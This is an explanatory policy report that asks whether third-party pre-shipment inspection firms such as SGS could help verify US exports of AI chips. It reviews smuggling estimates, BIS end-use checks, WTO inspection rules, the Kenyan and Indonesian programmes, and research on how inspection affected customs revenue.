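# Pre-Shipment Inspection by Third-Party Firms as a Model for Verifying AI Chip Exports

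## What is pre-shipment inspection, and why consider it for AI chips?

Pre-shipment inspection means checking goods before they leave the exporting country to see whether they match their documents. A private firm usually does this under contract to the importing country's government. According to *Preshipment Inspection*, a page from the Office of the United States Trade Representative, the firm typically verifies price, quantity and quality, and its clients are mainly the governments of developing and least developed countries. These governments have bought the service since the 1960s from companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas, Intertek and Cotecna.

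Governments hired inspectors largely to protect customs revenue and foreign currency. An importer who declares a $100,000 machine at $40,000 pays duty on $40,000, and a customs service with few trained staff may never notice. An importer can also overstate the price to get money out of a country that restricts foreign currency, by sending the inflated sum to a cooperative seller and keeping the difference in an account abroad. USTR lists undervaluation, capital flight and the general weakness of customs administrations as reasons for hiring inspectors.

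Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them to China. The agency in charge is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS has few people to send abroad, whereas inspection firms specialize in examining cargo. A BIS rule from January 2026 already requires outside laboratories to test chips bound for China.

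### From chip designer to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Companies sell accelerators individually, on modules, or already mounted in servers. They are expensive for their size. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites a Chinese customer's reported $120 million order for servers with 2,400 Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2023. That comes to $50,000 a chip.

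Few of these chips go straight from the designer to the user. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, trace Nvidia's sales channels. Some customers buy from Nvidia itself, and some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy from resellers, which are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. The resellers get their stock from a handful of big, well-known distributors, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics.

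Each sale along the way is a chance for diversion, meaning the movement of exported goods to a place, user or use that BIS has not authorised. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* He also said that American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so US officers have fewer chances to notice or stop a diverted shipment.

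### What an export licence controls

Most American exports do not need a licence. For controlled items, the Export Administration Regulations require the exporter to consider what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Depending on the answers, the exporter may have to apply to BIS for a licence, which BIS can refuse or grant with conditions. The exporter also files the shipment's details in a government database before the goods leave.

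Advanced AI chips came under these controls in October 2022, and BIS tightened the rules a year later. The tighter rules made smuggling more attractive, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of the trade by the research group Epoch AI.

The regulations also apply, at least on paper, to foreign firms that resell the chips. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia or a server builder is not liable for what a reseller does later unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. The seller must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid information. But a seller who asks and is told a plausible lie may well have met its duty, even though the chips are on their way to China. Penalising the foreign reseller is harder still, since a criminal case needs an arrest and usually an extradition.

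### Two things an inspector might certify

A certificate could cover the configuration of a chip or server, including its model, computing speed, memory, links to other chips and firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware). A different certificate could cover its destination, meaning the place and end user for which BIS authorised the export. Either could be certified without the other, although people often use "verifying a shipment" as if it always meant both.

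Suppose BIS licenses the sale of fifty servers, each holding eight H100s, to a cloud company in the United Arab Emirates. The exporter declares H100s but ships servers with B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip. The servers go to the right building in Abu Dhabi and stay there, so an official who visits and counts fifty servers won't notice the substitution.

Now imagine that all 400 chips are H100s, as the exporter declared. An inspector at the airport opens the crates, reads the labels, tests a few chips and signs an honest certificate. A month after delivery, the cloud company sells the servers to a broker, who sends them to China. This time the exporter's declaration was right about the configuration but wrong about the destination, which the inspector could not have discovered by examining the shipment.

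The known smuggling cases mainly concern where the chips go. Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese sellers told reporters they buy through overseas shell companies and relabel shipments as tea or toys. Although the labels misdescribe the goods, their purpose is to get them past officials to a forbidden buyer. Avellar and Grunewald also raise the separate question of how the owner uses the computing power once the chips are running, which inspecting a shipment cannot answer.

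### How many chips go astray

Nobody has an exact count of the AI chips smuggled into China. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Their estimate comes from a probabilistic model that extrapolates from cases reported in the press. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. They describe that data as patchy and probably unreliable.

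Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were diverted to China in 2024 and 2025. The first counted alleged diversions from indictments and news investigations, then scaled up the total to account for undetected cases. The second multiplied the likely number of grey-market vendors in China by the likely sales volume of each. Combining the two methods gives a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

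The table gives the estimates in number of chips, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare them, with 90% ranges in brackets. The middle row is a projection by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
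| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement among these figures offers limited reassurance, because they share inputs. Zakaria started from the CNAS number for 2024, and Epoch AI also took much of its vendor arithmetic from CNAS. The most important assumption is the share of smuggling that ever becomes known. Epoch AI uses a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Moving from one end of that range to the other, with everything else fixed, changes the export-side total by a factor of eight.

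The documented allegations are stronger evidence, though still uncertain. They total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of that comes from an indictment over $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro and press reports of chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the known schemes set a minimum for the actual total. Epoch AI says the actual total could be higher or lower, since courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI's more cautious reading seems right, but the best guess is still a trade in the hundreds of thousands of chips.

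### The checks BIS makes now

BIS mainly uses end-use checks to find out where exported goods have gone. Specialists in the United States pick a transaction that looks risky, and an export control officer stationed abroad visits the foreign company. The visit is called a pre-license check if it takes place before BIS decides on the license, and a post-shipment verification if it takes place after delivery, to see whether the goods are there and in proper use. The result is "favorable", "unfavorable" or, if the officer could not complete the check, "unverified". This can happen, for instance, when the officer cannot find the company.

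The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a review of the controls on Russia and Belarus, counted 2,988 end-use checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about 1,500 a year for all goods and all countries. When choosing what to check, one BIS specialist searched transactions up to a year old, another went back five years, and none of the specialists had carried out a risk assessment. Of the 676 checks that related mainly to Russia or Belarus, 38 came back unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS took that combined rate of nearly 20% as a sign that its checks work, but it could equally mean that more checks would find more problems.

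BIS has few enforcement staff abroad. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes that BIS accredit private firms to look for diversion. The essay counts one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region through which the Super Micro servers allegedly passed. That count may be out of date. BIS had 12 such officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, agency head Kessler (2026) asked Congress for money to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65.

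The budget is also growing, from a low base. BIS had $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote in mid-2025. The administration asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and Congress provided $235 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The request for fiscal 2027 is $450 million. As part of that request, Kessler wants to increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. He told Congress that his officials have more cases and leads than they can handle. The servers in the Super Micro indictment alone were worth more than ten times the agency's 2026 budget.

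The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), released in June, looked more closely at the checks in China. From fiscal year 2020 through 2024, BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong, while the United States sent about 9.3 million exports there. That is roughly one approved verification for every 14,600 shipments, but the ratio is unfair to BIS. In its reply to the Russia audit, the agency objected that most American exports fall outside its jurisdiction or pose no security risk, and the fair comparison would be with controlled goods alone. Even so, 642 verifications in five years is only about 128 a year across all controlled products.

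BIS's handling of the 642 is harder to excuse. It had left 99 of them open in its case system for months or years, including 23 for which no officer had ever made the visit. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not rated them and submitted them for closure on time, and half had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to add the Chinese parties in 13 cases to its watch list and failed to start preliminary investigations in 5. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the case system cannot send reminders.

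BIS accepted both recommendations but disputed the headline finding that it had "not taken adequate action", arguing that end-use checks are only one part of enforcement. The public version of the audit redacts the contents of the 23 unchecked shipments, but they were worth about $1.75 million in total, so they cannot have included a large order of AI servers. The audit provides evidence about how BIS manages its inspections, but little about chips in particular.

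### Whose inspector?

An inspection firm could add staff and routine checks to this system, but governments designed pre-shipment inspection for a different client. In the classic arrangement, the importing country's government hires the firm to verify goods entering its own territory, and an importer who might be cheating is subject to its laws. The firm can check the facts that government cares about, such as price, quantity and quality, when the goods are loaded.

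With AI chips, the exporting side wants the verification, and the breach it fears most happens after delivery, in another country's jurisdiction. The destination country's government may not want to help. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, and Grunewald and Fist report that Chinese law and a US-China agreement limit what BIS can investigate there. Countries along the route vary in their willingness to help. Singapore has arrested three people on suspicion of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, which suggests that some of these countries will act when a case is big enough. And because the chips are made in factories abroad, they may not ship from the United States, so the US government could need another government's consent even to inspect them before departure.

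## How does a government-contracted inspection work?

The classic inspection starts in the importing country, before anyone examines the goods. SGS's undated guide for sellers, *Guide de l'exportateur*, and a US government guide for American exporters, *When Is Pre-Shipment Inspection Required?*, describe much the same procedure. Suppose a company in West Africa buys 400 electric water pumps from an Italian factory for $300,000, and the buyer's government has hired SGS to inspect imports.

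### From import order to customs release

The buyer first applies for an import licence and tells SGS's local office about the purchase. That office sends an inspection order to SGS in Italy. The order lists the description and value of the pumps, the names and addresses of the buyer and seller, the country of supply, and the tariff code the buyer has declared, which determines the duty rate.

SGS in Italy then sends the factory a form. The factory must supply copies of the sales documents and, where relevant, technical data sheets, test certificates, price lists and packing details. It also says where the pumps are and when it would like them inspected. SGS usually wants three working days' notice.

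Meanwhile, SGS can start checking the price by comparing the declared $750 a pump with the range of prices in its records for identical or similar pumps sold to the same country. If the declared price is at or above the bottom of that range, SGS accepts it. If it is lower, SGS asks the factory to justify it, and reports a doubt to customs if the justification is weak. SGS also accepts the declared price when it has no comparable sale on record, so the check is weakest for new or unusual products. SGS gives an opinion on the tariff code too, but both opinions are advisory, and the customs service makes the decision.

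On the agreed day an inspector visits the factory or warehouse and checks that the pumps match the description, quantity and specification in the documents. The factory has to provide workers to unpack and repack the crates, and scales if the inspector needs them. Traditionally SGS examined every shipment. Some governments later asked it to select shipments by risk, or to audit the manufacturer's quality controls and inspect less often.

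The inspector may also send samples to a laboratory, watch the manufacturer's own tests, or ask for the manufacturer's test certificates. SGS keeps samples for three months, and the factory has to replace them. Some governments want an inspector to seal a full container after watching workers load it.

SGS tells the factory whether the result is satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory. A conditional result depends on something still to come, such as a laboratory report. If the inspector finds 380 pumps instead of 400, or a cheaper model, the factory can correct the problem and ask for a second visit. The buyer can also agree in writing to accept the goods as they are, if the import rules allow it. Letting the buyer do this is sensible when the inspection protects the buyer, but it would be a bad rule for AI chips, because the buyer may be part of a scheme to divert them.

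After a satisfactory result, the factory has up to two months to ship the pumps. It sends SGS the final invoice and often the bill of lading, which is the carrier's receipt for the cargo. SGS normally issues its certificate, usually called a Clean Report of Findings in English, within two working days of receiving the right documents, or one day for air freight. The buyer gets the original certificate. The seller can get a copy of its invoice with an SGS security label, which a bank may want to see before it pays. If problems remain, SGS issues a discrepancy report or a formal refusal.

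When the pumps arrive, the buyer uses the certificate to get them through customs. Goods that arrive uninspected usually have to go to a nearby country for inspection, or the importer faces heavy penalties. The importing government can therefore enforce the system at its own border.

### Who pays, and what the firm owes

Either the importing government or the importer pays for the inspection. The seller pays for unpacking, handling and repacking, and SGS can also bill the seller for a wasted visit or a long wait.

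Fees vary by contract, but Kenya's are public. The Kenya Bureau of Standards' *PVoC Program Operations Manual* (2026) sets the standard fee at 0.60% of the declared export value, with a minimum of $300 and a maximum of $3,500. The rate falls to 0.55% or 0.50% for products that the inspection firm has already registered or licensed. At the standard rate, inspecting the 400 pumps would cost $1,800. The fee covers document checks, physical inspection, sampling and container seals, but laboratory tests and repeat inspections cost extra.

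Inspection is expensive for small consignments because the $300 minimum fee is 6% of the value of a $5,000 shipment. The fee is capped at $3,500 for consignments worth more than about $583,000, which makes inspection very cheap relative to the value of large shipments. Twelve H100s at $50,000 each would exceed that threshold.

If a certificate turns out to be wrong, the firm may owe very little. SGS's *General Conditions for Product Conformity Assessment Services*, a set of standard terms under French law, limits the company's liability to ten times the fee or $20,000, whichever is less. The limit would be $18,000 for the pumps and $20,000 for a $120 million order of AI servers inspected at Kenya's maximum fee.

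Under the same terms, SGS is neither an insurer nor a guarantor, and it is not liable for wrong results caused by false information it was given. If a client asks SGS to witness another company's test, SGS need only attend and report the outcome, and it is not responsible for the equipment or the method. A government could negotiate for more, since any rules that govern SGS's work for public bodies override its standard terms. But according to a late-1990s trade handbook in the Commonwealth's online library, importers have no recourse against the inspection firm if the goods turn out to be wrong, because the firm's contract is with the government.

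### The WTO's rules for inspectors

Exporters in rich countries disliked the system. According to the handbook, inspection firms were telling them to lower prices they had already agreed with their customers, often without explaining how they had judged those prices. Inspections also delayed shipments, and exporters had no independent body to appeal to. Governments responded with the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Preshipment Inspection*, which took effect in 1995 and binds all WTO members. Most of its duties fall on the "user" government, which orders the inspection and must make sure that its contractor follows the rules.

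Article 2 contains most of these rules. The firm must apply the same objective procedures to all exporters, and its inspectors must all work to the same standard. It should inspect the goods in the customs territory they are leaving. If the goods are too complex to inspect there, or if both parties agree, the firm can inspect them where they were made. The firm judges quality and quantity by the standards in the sales contract, or by international standards if the contract has none.

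The firm must tell exporters in advance what information it needs and which criteria it will use. It cannot normally add requirements once the inspection date is set. It must inspect on that date unless both sides reschedule, or the exporter or an event outside the firm's control prevents the visit. Within five working days of receiving the final documents and completing the inspection, it must either issue a Clean Report of Findings or explain in writing why it will not.

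An inspection firm may reject an exporter's price only after comparing it with the prices of identical or similar goods exported from the same country at about the same time, under comparable terms. It must allow for factors such as order size, delivery dates and special designs, and give the exporter a chance to explain the price. It may not base its judgement on the cost of production or on the price of goods exported from another country.

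An exporter first takes a grievance to an official appointed by the inspection firm to hear appeals. Two working days after the grievance is submitted, either side can ask for an independent review under Article 4. The WTO, the International Chamber of Commerce (which represents exporters) and the inspection firms' federation jointly created the review body. A panel normally has three members: one chosen by the inspection firm, one chosen by the exporter, and an independent trade expert as chair. The panel should decide within eight working days, and its decision binds both parties.

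Exporters have made little or no use of this procedure. The US International Trade Administration's undated *Trade Guide* to the Agreement reports that nobody had ever brought a case. Exporters told the agency that they feared retaliation by the inspection firm or the importing country. They also had no assurance that a ruling would bind the firm in later cases, and they had to pay a deposit of 17,500 Swiss francs, or about $12,500 at the time. The lack of cases is therefore poor evidence that exporters were content. The guide lists common complaints from exporters, including slow inspections, unexplained rejections and demands for confidential information.

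### What an inspector may not ask for

The last of those complaints matters a great deal for AI chips, whose makers guard their designs closely. Under Article 2, an inspection firm must not ask an exporter for:

- manufacturing data about processes that are patented, licensed or undisclosed, or that have a patent pending
- unpublished technical data, except what is necessary to show that the goods comply with technical regulations or standards
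- internal pricing, including manufacturing costs
- profit levels
- the terms of contracts between the exporter and its suppliers, unless the inspection is impossible without them

The exporter may offer any of this voluntarily to support its case, but the firm cannot demand it.

An inspector working under these rules could count AI servers, read their labels and compare them with the invoice. The inspector could not demand a chip's circuit design or firmware source code merely out of doubt about what the chip was. Under the exception for technical regulations, however, the inspector could ask for unpublished data necessary to show compliance with, for example, the importing country's limit on a chip's computing speed. The Agreement does not define how much data is necessary, so the amount is open to argument.

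Article 2 also requires the firm to treat everything it learns as confidential unless it is already public. The firm may share confidential information only with the government that hired it, and only as far as that government customarily needs it for payment, customs, import licensing or currency control. In 1997 a WTO working party recommended that contracts or national laws spell out procedures to enforce these limits, and that a breach be grounds for action against the firm in the importing country's courts or agencies.

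This creates a problem for any plan to use an importing country's inspectors for American export control. Suppose Malaysia hired a firm to inspect AI servers bound for Malaysian buyers. If the firm noticed something odd in the exporter's unpublished sales documents, it could tell the Malaysian government but not BIS. The exporter could still give BIS the documents itself.

### Would the Agreement cover a check ordered by the exporting country?

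The WTO Agreement on Preshipment Inspection would not apply if the United States ordered a private firm to inspect chips bound for China. Article 1 limits the Agreement to inspections of "goods to be exported to the territory of the user Member", meaning the member whose government contracts for or mandates the inspection. In this case the user Member would be the United States, but the chips would be going to China.

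American exporters would then have no right under the Agreement to a decision within five days, an appeal or an independent review. The US government could let its inspectors demand unpublished technical data that the Agreement would otherwise protect. Any safeguards for exporters would have to come from American law or the contract with the inspection firm. Other WTO rules on trade restrictions might still apply.

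According to the handbook, a few governments have already used inspection firms to check their own exports. They wanted to catch exporters who understated their prices to keep money abroad. But those checks looked for false prices, which are visible in the documents at the time of export.

The result changes if the importing country orders the inspection. If the United Arab Emirates hired a firm to examine servers before they left for Abu Dhabi, the Agreement would cover at least the check of their configuration, which is reasonably a matter of "quality". The definition lists quality, quantity, price and customs classification, but not who will use the goods or whether they will stay where they are sent. The Agreement would therefore not cover checks on those two points, even if the importing government ordered them.

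The Agreement also does little to give American officials access to foreign factories. Under a footnote to Article 1, no member has to let another government's own agencies carry out inspections on its territory.

### From prices to product standards

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, a treaty to speed up customs procedures that entered into force in 2017, has since made much of the original business illegal. Article 10.5 forbids members to require pre-shipment inspection "in relation to tariff classification and customs valuation". Rich countries had to comply at once, but developing countries had their own schedules, so they may have kept their price inspections for some years after 2017.

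The second part of the article lets governments use other types of pre-shipment inspection and only encourages them not to introduce or apply new requirements. The International Trade Centre's *Technical note on the WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* describes this as a best-efforts provision that creates no legal obligation. The article doesn't cover inspections for plant and animal health. The Centre, a UN and WTO agency that helps small businesses trade, argues that customs services don't need pre-shipment inspectors to check prices and tariff codes if they target risky shipments and audit importers after the goods have cleared customs.

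Article 10.5 would not prevent an importing government from checking the configuration of AI chips, because such a check has nothing to do with the duty owed on them. A government that introduced one would go against the encouragement in the article's second part, but it would not break a rule.

Inspection firms have meanwhile expanded into conformity programmes, in which an importing government requires exporters to show, before shipping, that their products meet its technical standards. The inspector now mainly checks whether a product such as a kettle is safe, rather than whether the exporter has reported its price honestly. Governments justify these programmes under a different WTO treaty, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which allows technical rules that serve legitimate aims such as health and safety.

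SGS described the usual procedure in a 2022 article. The exporter submits test reports, preferably from an accredited laboratory, along with other evidence of quality. If the documents fall short, the manufacturer has to send the product for testing. An inspector then examines the shipment, on site or over a video link, to confirm that the goods match the ones that passed. The firm issues a certificate of conformity if they match and a non-conformity report if they don't. The inspection therefore ties a particular shipment to a test that may have been done elsewhere on a different unit.

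### Kenya's certificate of conformity

Kenya has run a programme of this kind since 2005. The Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) hires inspection firms on three-year contracts. The previous contracts for general goods expired on 8 February 2026, according to KEBS's *Public Notice on Expiry of PVoC Contracts for General Goods* (2026). Nine firms hold the new contracts, including SGS, Bureau Veritas, Intertek and Cotecna. This is SGS's seventh contract in a row, according to its *Three-Year Kenyan PVoC Contract Awarded for 2026-2029 Cycle* (2026).

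KEBS divides the exporting countries into eight zones. Eight firms compete for work in the zone that contains China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Mongolia, while SGS is the only firm covering Latin America. An exporter whose goods fail with one firm may not take them to another, but it can start with the firm it expects to be most lenient. Goods from the United States, Canada and most of Europe are outside the programme, and KEBS inspects them when they arrive. An AI server shipped to Nairobi from Taiwan would therefore appear to need a certificate before departure, but the same server shipped from California would not.

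How closely anyone looks at a shipment depends on the route to certification:

- Route A requires both a test and a physical inspection of the consignment. For containers from China and the United Arab Emirates, the firm must also apply a seal and record the seal and container numbers on the certificate.
- Route B is for exporters who often send the same product. The firm registers the product for a year, decides from a risk assessment how much to check each time, and must inspect and test at least twice in that year.
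- Route C is for manufacturers with a quality management system. The firm audits the factory and licenses its products for up to three years, with further checks at the factory.

For machinery, the KEBS manual accepts test reports from the manufacturer's own laboratory if the laboratory is certified to ISO 9001, a general quality management standard. A similar rule for chips would be convenient for the chipmaker, but a government that distrusted the company would want independent tests.

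The inspection firms must carry out a physical inspection within four working days of a complete request for sea freight, and within one for air freight, unless the exporter asks for another date. Goods that arrive with a certificate normally enter without further checks, although KEBS can select consignments for further testing. KEBS refuses entry to goods with a non-conformity report. Goods with neither document face inspection at the port.

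SGS's *Pre-Export Verification of Conformity (PVoC) Program in Kenya* describes a Kenyan certificate as evidence that the products comply with the applicable standards and technical regulations. The certificate does not cover who will own or use the products after customs releases them.

### Indonesia's Surveyor Report

Indonesia's scheme is closer to the older type of inspection. The Ministry of Trade's general import regulation, *Permendag No 16 Tahun 2025* (2025), requires a "surveyor", an inspection firm appointed by the trade minister, to check certain goods. The ministry can require this for goods that may threaten national security, health, safety, the environment or public morals, and for staple goods, used machinery and supplies for strategic industries. The surveyor normally examines the goods abroad, in the country of origin or at the place of loading.

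The surveyor then issues a Surveyor Report attesting that the imported goods meet the requirements. The report must contain at least its number and date, the tariff code, the quantity, and the port of destination. It is valid for one shipment and one customs declaration, so an importer cannot reuse it. Indonesian officials compare the report's number, tariff code and port with those on the declaration. Comparing tariff codes comes close to what Article 10.5 prohibits, but the regulation treats the report as evidence of conformity and does not use it to set the duty.

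Indonesia requires a Surveyor Report for many electronic products. The Ministry of Finance's *Keputusan Menteri Keuangan Republik Indonesia Nomor 32/KM.4/2025* (2025), which took effect in August 2025, lists 142 entries, from rice cookers to laptops. It does not mention AI servers by name, but they may fall under one of its catch-all entries for other data-processing units.

The scheme is still changing. Mulyani (2026) reported in the Jakarta Globe article *Indonesia changes import rules to ease cargo delays, improve compliance* that officials had found the import permit number on a Surveyor Report did not always match the one on the customs declaration. Since July 2026 the numbers have had to match, and officials must be able to trace them across the government's computer systems. The match matters because an inspection is of little use if customs cannot tell which shipment the certificate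 belongs to.

### What the certificate proves

A certificate for the 400 pumps would be good evidence that the pumps the inspector examined in the Italian warehouse matched their documents on the day of the inspection. SGS says its conformity certificates reflect the facts it recorded "at the time of its intervention only" and within the limits of the client's instructions. If the client asked only for a count, the certificate is no evidence about the motors.

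The inspector opened only some of the crates, so the certificate covers the remaining pumps by inference. The reliability of that inference depends on how many crates the inspector opened and who chose them. Under Kenya's Routes B and C, the evidence may be even less direct, because the firm can rely partly on tests of earlier shipments or on a factory audit.

The date on the certificate can also mislead. SGS issues it after receiving the final documents, which may be weeks after the inspector's visit, and the factory has up to two months to ship. Someone could swap the pumps in the meantime. A numbered seal on the container makes this harder, because customs can check on arrival that the seal is intact and has the right number. The seal protects the pumps only until someone legitimately opens the container, usually when the buyer takes delivery.

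Both the Indonesian report and the shipping documents supporting a classic certificate can name a port or a consignee, the party due to receive the goods. An inspector can confirm that these names match the licence and the invoice. This shows where the parties said the goods would go when they filled in the papers.

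## Did contracted inspection work for the governments that used it?

Contracted inspection probably worked on average. Governments that hired inspection firms later collected more import duty, and in the first few years the extra duty seems to have exceeded the fees. But in the Philippines, importers got around a stricter inspection rule, and the government lost money on it. In Argentina and Indonesia, importers may have understated their prices more after inspection began.

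### Import duties after inspection began

Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, compiled the broadest evidence, using tax figures for 104 developing countries from 1980 to 2000. The estimates rest mainly on the 19 countries that had figures from both before and after they started an inspection programme. The other countries help to show how import duties were changing elsewhere at the time. Yang treats Indonesia's 1985 contract with SGS as the first programme, so the study does not cover the inspection contracts of the 1960s and 1970s.

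Yang found that import duties were about 22% higher in the first five years of an inspection programme than they would otherwise have been, with different versions of the calculation giving 15% to 30%. He compared each country with its own past, allowing for its long-run trend and for changes that affected all countries in a given year. Comparing countries with and without inspection would have been misleading because those that hired inspectors were already poorer and had more corrupt bureaucracies.

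The published estimate is considerably lower than the one in an earlier working paper, also called *Integrity for Hire*. The working paper put the effect at 6 to 8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would leave duties roughly a third to a half higher after five years.

Duties might have risen for reasons unrelated to inspection, such as an economic boom or a more honest government. Those changes should also have raised revenue from other taxes, such as income and consumption taxes, but Yang found almost no change in that revenue when inspection began. That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 21%. The effect on import duties also stayed the same when Yang adjusted for each country's other tax revenue, which is more reassuring.

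The comparison with other taxes cannot separate the effect of inspection from that of another customs reform made at the same time. Suppose a new customs chief fired corrupt officers in the same year that SGS started work. Revenue from import duties would rise and income tax revenue would not, even if inspection had no effect. This is a realistic worry, because countries were about four times as likely to start a programme in the year after they got a new finance minister. Yang found that average tariff rates did not change noticeably when inspection began. When Yang estimated the effect of programmes within periods when the national leader, the finance minister and the head of customs all stayed in office, the estimate for the first five years grew to about 33%.

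This makes it more likely that inspection caused the increase, but doesn't prove it. A minister can hire inspectors and reform customs during the same term. Ministers who are good at collecting duty may also keep their jobs longer, which would inflate the estimate.

Trade statistics provide another kind of evidence. If other countries record $100 million of exports to Kenya, but Kenya records only $80 million of imports from them, importers may have undervalued some of the goods. Yang found that the ratio of recorded imports to partners' recorded exports improved by roughly 7% in the first five years of inspection. Importers also seemed to misclassify fewer goods to get a lower tariff. This part of the study included only nine countries with before-and-after data, but the result is consistent with inspectors making false declarations harder.

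The evidence for older programmes is weaker. From the sixth year onwards, duties were more than 50% higher than expected, but the improvement in the trade statistics had disappeared. Other taxes also began to rise slightly around the ninth year, which suggests governments had made other reforms by then. Yang considers the long-run effect speculative.

### Was it worth the fees?

Yang's estimates imply that inspection raised more in duties than it cost in fees. A country that imports $1 billion of goods a year would collect $152.5 million in duty at the average rate for the 19 countries before inspection. Inspecting 90% of the goods for a fee of 1% of their value would cost $9 million. If duties rose by 15%, the low end of Yang's range, the government would collect about $23 million more a year, roughly two and a half times the fees. The ratio in the earlier working paper was about five.

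In this example the programme breaks even if duties rise by 6%. Yang's main estimate of 22% has a margin of error from about 9% to 36%, which is entirely above the break-even point. But the cautious estimate of 15% has a margin from about 1% to 32%, so a typical programme could have lost money under that estimate. The calculation measures only whether the treasury came out ahead, which was the main reason for hiring the inspectors. It leaves out their other effects on the economy, including any effect on consumer prices.

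### Importers who changed routes

Inspection can work well on the goods that inspectors see and still fail overall, because importers may ship their goods in ways that avoid it. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, studied a case of this in the Philippines. From late 1989 to early 1992, the Philippine government required inspection only for imports from nine Asian economies, including Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, so Yang could use imports from elsewhere as a comparison.

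At first, shipments worth less than $5,000 were exempt. Importers avoided inspection by splitting orders into small batches, or by declaring a somewhat larger shipment at just under $5,000. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning either time.

Importers then made more use of export processing zones, which were also exempt from inspection. Licensed manufacturers in these zones can import materials duty-free. Local informants told Yang that some goods sent to the zones ended up on the domestic market. The table shows each type of shipment as a share of imports by value, before the first change to the limit and after the second.

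| Type of shipment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From inspected countries, worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| From inspected countries, sent to export zones | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| From other countries, worth $500 to $5,000 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| From other countries, sent to export zones | 5.2% | 5.7% |

After adjusting for the mix of products and countries, Yang estimated that the stricter rule reduced small shipments by 1.6 percentage points and increased shipments to the zones by 2.7 points. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs, which suggests that importers wanted to avoid duty, not just the delay of an inspection. Some may have avoided duty legally, by moving a real factory into a zone.

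Yang could not tell whether total duty avoidance changed. The best estimate was a small increase, but the margin of error included a moderate fall. Importers may also have used routes that never appear in customs records.

It is clearer that the government lost money. It paid at least $225 for each inspection, even for a shipment worth only $600. Over the next 15 months, about 125,000 shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 arrived from the inspected countries, and inspecting them cost $28 million. Yang estimates that the government lost another $33.3 million in duty on goods that moved to the zones, assuming that these goods would otherwise have paid the average tariff. The gains came to $24.6 million, leaving a net loss of $36.8 million.

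Yang explains the shift with a model. Suppose an importer owes duty of *D* and smuggles a share *s* of the goods. The importer saves *D* × *s*, but pays a fixed cost *F* to set up the scheme and a further *c* × *s*², which rises steeply because large-scale smuggling is harder to hide. The most profitable share to smuggle is *D*/2*c*, and the profit is *D*²/4*c* − *F*.

Splitting shipments is cheap to set up but expensive to do on a large scale, so *F* is low and *c* is high. For export zones, *F* is high because only authorised firms can operate there, and *c* is low because customs officers give little attention to duty-free goods. When the government made it harder to split shipments, importers with enough duty at stake had a reason to pay for access to a zone. Since *c* is lower there, they might then smuggle a larger share of their goods than before.

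The logic is discouraging for AI chips, because a smuggler can afford an elaborate alternative route for a server worth $400,000 (eight H100s at $50,000 each).

Yang's two studies are compatible because the Philippine programme covered less than half of the country's imports at the time, whereas most programmes covered 80% to 90% and left importers fewer ways to avoid inspection. The Philippines extended inspection to nearly all imports in March 1992.

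### What customs did with the reports

Even a programme that covers nearly everything depends on the customs service, which can ignore the inspection firm's advice. Say SGS values the 400 pumps at $300,000, but the importer declares them at $200,000 and bribes an officer to accept the lower figure. With a 10% tariff, the government loses $10,000. The finance ministry can detect this by comparing SGS's report with the duty collected, but somebody there has to make the comparison and be willing to act on it.

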